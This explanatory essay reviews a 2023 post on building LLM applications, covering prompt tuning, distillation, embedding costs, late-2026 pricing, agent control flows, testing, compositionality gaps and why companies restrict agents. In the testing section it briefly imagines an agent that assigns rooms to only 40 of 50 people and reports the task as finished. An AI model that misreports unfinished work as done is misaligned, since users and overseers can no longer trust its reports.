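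Prompt tuning requires very little storage, because a company can keep one model and add a small learned prompt for each task. For the largest T5 model, Lester and colleagues calculated that a five-token prompt has 20,480 numbers to adjust, compared with 11 billion in the full model. Prompt tuning did as well as finetuning on SuperGLUE with that model, but not quite as well with smaller ones. The extra embeddings also somewhat increase the computation needed for inference, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient finetuning methods. Huyen noted that developers could use the method only with open models, because OpenAI's API didn't accept embeddings as input.

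Her other alternative was distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Her example was *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which a Stanford group had released in March 2023. The group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed some of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it write 52,000 more examples, for under $500. They then finetuned the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters, on those examples. This took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100. Huyen doesn't mention that the larger model wrote the instructions as well as the answers.

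The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This is impressive for $600, but it doesn't show that Alpaca had learned as many facts as the larger model. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test might be too small and narrow. They also found that Alpaca copied the general style of its training examples and seemed to hallucinate more often than text-davinci-003. For example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. A small model can learn to write like a large one from 52,000 examples without learning all the same facts, and a judge who doesn't check the facts may miss the difference.

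Alpaca was also unsuitable for production. The Stanford group behind it prohibited commercial use because LLaMA's license didn't allow it, OpenAI's terms banned using its output to develop competing models, and the group hadn't built adequate safety measures. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the group took down its public demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Huyen's post, published three weeks later, mentions neither the restrictions nor the withdrawal.

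### Embeddings and vector databases

Some models produce a single embedding for a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a shop's search engine can match "waterproof shoes for hiking" with a product called "Gore-Tex trail boots" even though they have no words in common. Huyen found this use of LLMs very promising for search and recommendations.

Embeddings were also cheap. OpenAI charged $0.0004 per 1,000 tokens, so embedding a 250-token product description cost $0.0001. Huyen's totals of $1 for 10,000 items and $100 for a million are correct. A shop usually pays this once per item, plus a tiny amount for each search. Two months after the post, OpenAI cut the price by 75%, to $25 for a million items.

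To find similar items quickly, the shop stores the embeddings in a vector database, which is designed to search for the closest lists of numbers. Huyen thought loading embeddings into such a database was the main cost for applications that need immediate results. She called 2023 "the year of vector databases" and named Pinecone, Qdrant, Weaviate and Chroma among the new ones.

### The same request in late 2026

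Huyen's prices are well out of date, as she expected. The table shows how the price of her GPT-4 example, with 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, has changed. The 2024 prices come from OpenAI's *Language models*, the GPT-6.2 prices from its *Flagship models*, and the GPT-6 Luna price from an OpenAI rate card for business customers.

| Model | Date of price | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of Huyen's example |
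|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (32,000-token version) | March 2023 | $60 / $120 | $0.624 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | $10 / $30 | $0.106 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | $8 / $40 | $0.088 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Late 2026 | $2 / $10 | $0.022 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Late 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0011 |

The price of OpenAI's top models fell sharply in the first year and has changed little since. The larger savings now come from using a smaller model. OpenAI recommends Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are newer than GPT-4, so Luna can probably do most of what GPT-4 did in 2023. Luna costs less than a five-hundredth as much as GPT-4 did, so Huyen's $312 experiment would now cost 55 cents. Inference at DoorDash's scale of ten billion requests a day would still cost $24 million a day with Luna, assuming 4,000 input and 4,000 output tokens per request.

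Prices per token also make current models look cheaper than they are. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays and waits for the extra tokens, as with chain-of-thought prompting. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in Huyen's example, the cost would rise from $0.088 to $0.168. With about 13,400 tokens, it would match the 2023 cost.

But developers no longer have to pay full price for repeated instructions. With prompt caching, the provider saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra instead of $8. If 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens are the same every time, each request after the first costs about $0.02, as long as the calculations are still saved. This gives a team much of the saving that Huyen expected from finetuning, without any training.

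Developers can now pay twice the price per token for OpenAI's fast mode, or 40% less for requests that can wait up to eight hours.

The limit on how many examples fit in a prompt also matters much less now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a listed maximum input of 922,000 tokens, enough for thousands of short examples. But filling it would cost about $18 per request, because OpenAI doubles the input price for very long prompts.

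### What deployed systems use

Most of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 relied on prompting, and 14 did no finetuning of their own. Five finetuned models on examples, though three of those did so only for some business clients. One used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Teams said that finetuning took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. Huyen had worried about rewriting prompts for a new model, but for these teams, retraining was more work.

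Cost mattered less to the interviewed teams than her post suggests. They often used the most powerful models they could get, because the running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors, engineers and other experts whose time the agents saved. This is consistent with the DoorDash example, since an agent that saves a doctor an hour can be worthwhile at several dollars per task, whereas a delivery estimate has to cost almost nothing. One team with a very large number of requests found the usual models too expensive, so it finetuned an open model and ran it on chips the company already had. Any project that cost too much to reach users would also be missing from the study.

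Of the 53 respondents who answered a survey question about response time, 66% said it was acceptable for their systems to take minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said that agents taking minutes were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. A half-second delay, which Huyen thought seemed high for many uses, would make no difference to an agent that prepares insurance paperwork in the background.

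Speed makes a big difference in a spoken conversation, and five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Of the four teams with strict latency limits, three used finetuned models and the fourth sped up an ordinary model with caching and similar methods. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that four teams are too few to establish a pattern. Still, a small finetuned model can be a sensible choice when a large one is too slow.

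Teams that want to finetune will soon need an alternative to OpenAI's self-service platform. OpenAI closed it to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training from 6 January 2027. The only models on OpenAI's finetuning price list are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it will shut both down on 14 January 2027.

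## How did the post propose to build larger applications, and which uses did it expect?

The controversy scorer needs only one call to a model, but Huyen expected most applications to need several steps.

### From a question to a database query

Huyen's example is a program that answers questions about a table of credit card transactions. A user asks how many unique merchants there are in Phoenix and what their names are. The program then carries out three tasks:

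1. A model turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.
2. The database software runs the query.
3. A model turns the result into a sentence saying that there are nine merchants and naming them.

For the first task, the model might write `SELECT DISTINCT merchant FROM transactions WHERE city = 'Phoenix'`. The developer has to put the names of the table and its columns in the prompt, but not the transactions themselves, and a company may have millions of those. When Huyen pasted some data directly into gpt-3.5-turbo, the model seemed to detect patterns, but she noted that most production data is too large for a prompt.

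### Tools, agents and control flows

The program that runs the SQL query is one example of a tool. Huyen's others were search, a web browser, a calculator and a program that runs commands on a computer. She considered plugins basically the same as tools. OpenAI had announced plugins but not yet opened them to the public.

Huyen reported that people often used the word "agent" for any application that carries out several tasks under a control flow, meaning the order and conditions in which the tasks run. By this definition, the Phoenix program is an agent, even though a programmer fixed all three steps in advance. But some people in her network resisted the word because it already had other meanings, for example in reinforcement learning.

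She described four control flows:

- **Sequential:** the program runs one task after another, as in the Phoenix example.
- **Parallel:** it runs several tasks at the same time.
- **If statement:** it chooses between tasks depending on the input.
- **Loop:** it repeats a task until some condition holds, for example following links from a web page until it has enough information to answer the question.

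In her August 2024 update, Huyen wrote that many uses need tasks to run in parallel, which she had rarely seen in 2023. In *Agents*, a post adapted from her book, Huyen (2025) describes a shopper who asks for best-selling products under $100. The agent finds the top 100 products and then looks up the price of each. If each lookup takes half a second, doing them one by one takes 50 seconds, while doing them all at once could take about half a second.

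A model can also decide which step comes next. Huyen sketched a prompt that lists three options: search for current events or products, the SQL executor for information in a database, and chat for general information. Following the prompt, the model writes a thought, the action it has chosen and the input for that action. The application runs the chosen tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. For the Phoenix question, the model should choose SQL. But a question about the company's own products fits the descriptions of both search and SQL, so the developer would need to word those descriptions more carefully.

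Model providers have since built this into their APIs as function calling. The developer declares each tool's name, purpose and parameters, and the model returns a structured request to use one. Huyen explains that some providers guarantee that the request names a real tool, but none can guarantee the right parameter values. A model asked to convert 120 pounds to kilograms might call the right converter but pass it 100.

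By 2025, people used "agent" more often for systems in which the model chooses the steps. Willison (2025) summarized the definition in *Agents* as LLM systems that plan an approach and then run tools in a loop until they achieve a goal. In one of Huyen's newer examples, a user asks an agent to project a hat's sales over the next three months. The agent fetches five years of sales figures and decides that they aren't enough. Without having been told to look at marketing, it then fetches data on past campaigns before making the projection.

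### Testing the parts and the whole

Huyen advised building and testing each task separately before combining them. She said an application can fail because a task or the control flow goes wrong, or because the overall answer is wrong even though every task gives a correct result. For example, if the transaction table lists "Joe's Diner" and "Joes Diner" as separate merchants, the query correctly returns nine different names and the final sentence correctly reports them, but Phoenix has only eight merchants.

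She therefore recommended tests of each component, of the control flow and of the whole application. For the Phoenix program, they might look like this:

| Part | Test input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | The Phoenix question | A query that finds the right rows in a small test table |
| Writing the answer | The question and nine names | A sentence with the number nine and all nine names |
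| Choosing a tool | "Who won last night's game?" | Search |
| Whole application | The Phoenix question, with one merchant spelled two ways | Eight merchants |

Only the last test would catch the duplicate diner. The first test compares the rows the query returns, because two differently worded queries can both be right.

This is harder when the model makes its own plan, since the developer can't list every sequence of steps. In *Agents*, Huyen recommends having the model write a plan and running that plan only if it passes a check. A simple check can reject any plan that uses a nonexistent tool. She also suggests generating several plans for each test task and counting how many are valid. Some failures show up only at the end. An agent might plan a trip that goes over the user's budget, or assign hotel rooms to only 40 of 50 people and report the task as finished.

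### The compositionality gap

For failures in which all the parts are right, Huyen cited Press and colleagues (2022) and what she called the "composability gap". The paper's term is "compositionality gap", as Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, confirm. Her definition was right:

gap = combined questions answered wrongly / all combined questions

Both counts include only questions for which the model answers every sub-question correctly. For example, a model may correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971 as the year Boyne was born, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. If it answers both sub-questions correctly for 80 out of 100 books and gets the combined question wrong for 20 of those 80, the gap is 25%.

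Press and colleagues found the gap in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on four kinds of two-step task, with 100 examples of each. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

Reasoning doesn't always help much. The questions in *AgentCoMa* (2025) combine a commonsense step with a mathematical one. On average, models solved both steps separately in 80% of cases but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly, a gap of at least 36% by the definition above. The drop in accuracy was just as large for reasoning models. In mathematics, *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classed 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model, as composition failures. Some of these were grading errors, and removing them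 reduced the range to 24–37%.

These studies mostly concern a model that has to combine the steps by itself, whereas the Phoenix program passes the result of each task to the next. The gap is therefore more a reason to split up a problem, as Huyen proposed, than a description of what goes wrong once it is split. The mathematics study offers some support for this. Its researchers took 18 problem families they had judged to be genuine composition failures and gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a plan and all the correct intermediate answers. The model solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. However, a real application has to produce its own intermediate answers, and some will be wrong.

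### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98.5% | 95% | 61% |

Huyen uses the 95% figures in *Agents* to explain why agents need more powerful models than simpler applications do. In a 2025 keynote summarized by the conference organizer AI Engineer, her example was a 2% error rate per step, which makes about 18% of ten-step tasks fail.

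Real agents can do better than the formula predicts. If an agent with a 95% success rate notices and fixes half of its errors, the rate rises to 97.5% per step and 78% over ten steps. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that misunderstands the request may get all ten steps of one task wrong, when the same number of independent errors could have spoiled ten tasks. The formula is most useful as a warning that a step can look reliable on its own and still fail too often for a long task.

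### Why companies limit what agents do

In the 2025 study of deployed agents, Pan and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 teams they interviewed used workflows that developers had defined in advance. For example, one agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each task but can't change the overall sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with automated checks on the agent's work.

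The survey results were similar. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their systems ran at most 10 steps before a human stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. (The main text of the paper gives the first limit as "fewer than 10", but the abstract says at most 10.)

These limits look cautious given how quickly models are improving in tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time the model takes may be very different. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling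 every four months, and the November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer.

A company usually needs a success rate far above 50%. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human, say, 27 hours. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of human work, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The risk isn't constant, but the calculation shows how much shorter the usable tasks become when failures are expensive.

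Many business tasks are also hard to check. A coding agent can run tests and try again, but the insurance agent's developers may learn about a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. METR's results suggest that models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

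The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in everyday work. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimates are partly extrapolated, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would be a good reason for a company to test an agent on its own tasks.

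Huyen also advises asking a human to approve risky operations, such as changing a database. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents in this way. For example, one agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the systems itself.

The two sets of findings are about a year apart, and steps vary in length, so ten steps could include several long ones. Companies may well have loosened their limits since 2025. But even a more capable model needs a limit if nobody can quickly tell whether its work is right.

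### Programming, assistants and companions

Programming has been the clearest success among the uses in Part 3. Huyen described LLMs as "incredibly good at writing and debugging code", and pointed to GitHub Copilot and to demos such as a clone of the game Flappy Bird. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its coding agent, Claude Code, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic has an interest in that figure because it sells Claude Code, and the share of code written doesn't measure the share of work done. Lyu and colleagues also note that Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, passed $2 billion in annualized revenue within four years. As writing code became easier, the practitioners they interviewed spent more of their effort reviewing code and evaluating agents.

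Huyen called AI assistants the most popular consumer use and thought the ultimate goal was an assistant that could help with everything. Most agents in use in 2025 were much narrower. Pan and colleagues describe agents that help clinicians obtain insurance approvals and help engineers sort out technical incidents. Of the systems they surveyed, 52% mainly served a company's own employees, a setting where mistakes do less harm and experts can correct them.

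Huyen treated chatbots for companionship as a separate category. She considered Character.ai, where users create and share characters, probably the most interesting of these companies, though none of the popular characters she tried could hold a conversation yet. Character.ai was facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers when it announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

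### Learning

Huyen expected LLMs to summarize books, write quizzes, comment on essays, explain mathematics and argue either side of a debate. She had generated quizzes on her own book and thought they were pretty good. She also knew that students used ChatGPT to do their homework, because they filled OpenAI's Discord server with complaints whenever ChatGPT went down.

In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students through a problem with questions and hints. This is close to the tutoring Huyen had in mind. It doesn't prevent cheating, though, since a student can turn it off and ask for the answer.

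### Questions about company data

The Phoenix program is an example of what Huyen called "talk-to-your-data", which she thought was the most popular use among companies. The data could also be contracts, résumés or a company's policies, and the same approach could produce a customer support chatbot. She was right about the demand. Retrieval was the leading topic in the practitioners' videos, and nine of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed built it into their agents. But not every popular project was worthwhile. In *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications*, Huyen complained that companies had collected ideas from all their employees and ended up with "a million text-to-SQL models".

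Her doubt that start-ups in this category could compete with Google or Notion was partly right. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini assistant, which can answer questions about files in Drive, to its standard business subscriptions. A start-up that offered only this feature would have been competing with a product its customers already had.

However, Glean, which sells search and question-answering across many workplace applications, raised $150 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $7.2 billion. That doesn't prove the business is defensible, but investors evidently thought it could be. A company's information is often spread over many systems, each with its own rules about who can see what. Connecting them is a lot of work, and Google has less reason to do it well for its competitors' products. Pan and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 teams wrote their own agent software instead of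 using an existing framework, partly because they had to connect it to the company's existing systems. Huyen's argument therefore applies more strongly to a start-up that searches one product than to one that connects many.

### Search, sales and search-engine optimization

Huyen illustrated how LLMs could improve shopping with the search "things you need for camping in oregon in november". An ordinary shop search looks for products that match those words. In her design, a model first turns the request into a list of products, such as a waterproof tent and a warm sleeping bag, and the shop then searches its catalog for each. In November 2025, OpenAI released a shopping research feature for ChatGPT that writes a buyer's guide based on a shopper's answers to questions about their needs. This is a more elaborate version of her idea, but it runs in a chatbot instead of a shop's search box, so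 the shop has less control over what customers see.

She was less enthusiastic about using LLMs to write sales emails, because "nobody really wants more or better sales emails". She thought it was more useful to gather information about a potential customer's needs. One agent in the study by Pan and colleagues also supports sales staff, by helping them with customer care instead of sending more messages.

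Huyen made two predictions about search-engine optimization (SEO), the practice of making web pages rank higher in search results. She expected companies to flood search engines with generated pages, and she already knew of a few start-ups selling unlimited content for any keyword. She also expected companies to look for ways to get their products and content into LLMs' answers.

The second forecast has become a business. In November 2025, Adobe agreed to buy the SEO company Semrush for $1.9 billion, and gave the growing importance of visibility in AI answers as a main reason. The deal shows that companies will pay for such services, but it doesn't show how well the services work. A company can check its position in a list of search results, but an LLM may recommend different products when a customer rewords the question or asks it again. To measure an improvement, the company would have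 to ask many versions of the question many times, much as Huyen advised developers to test their prompts.
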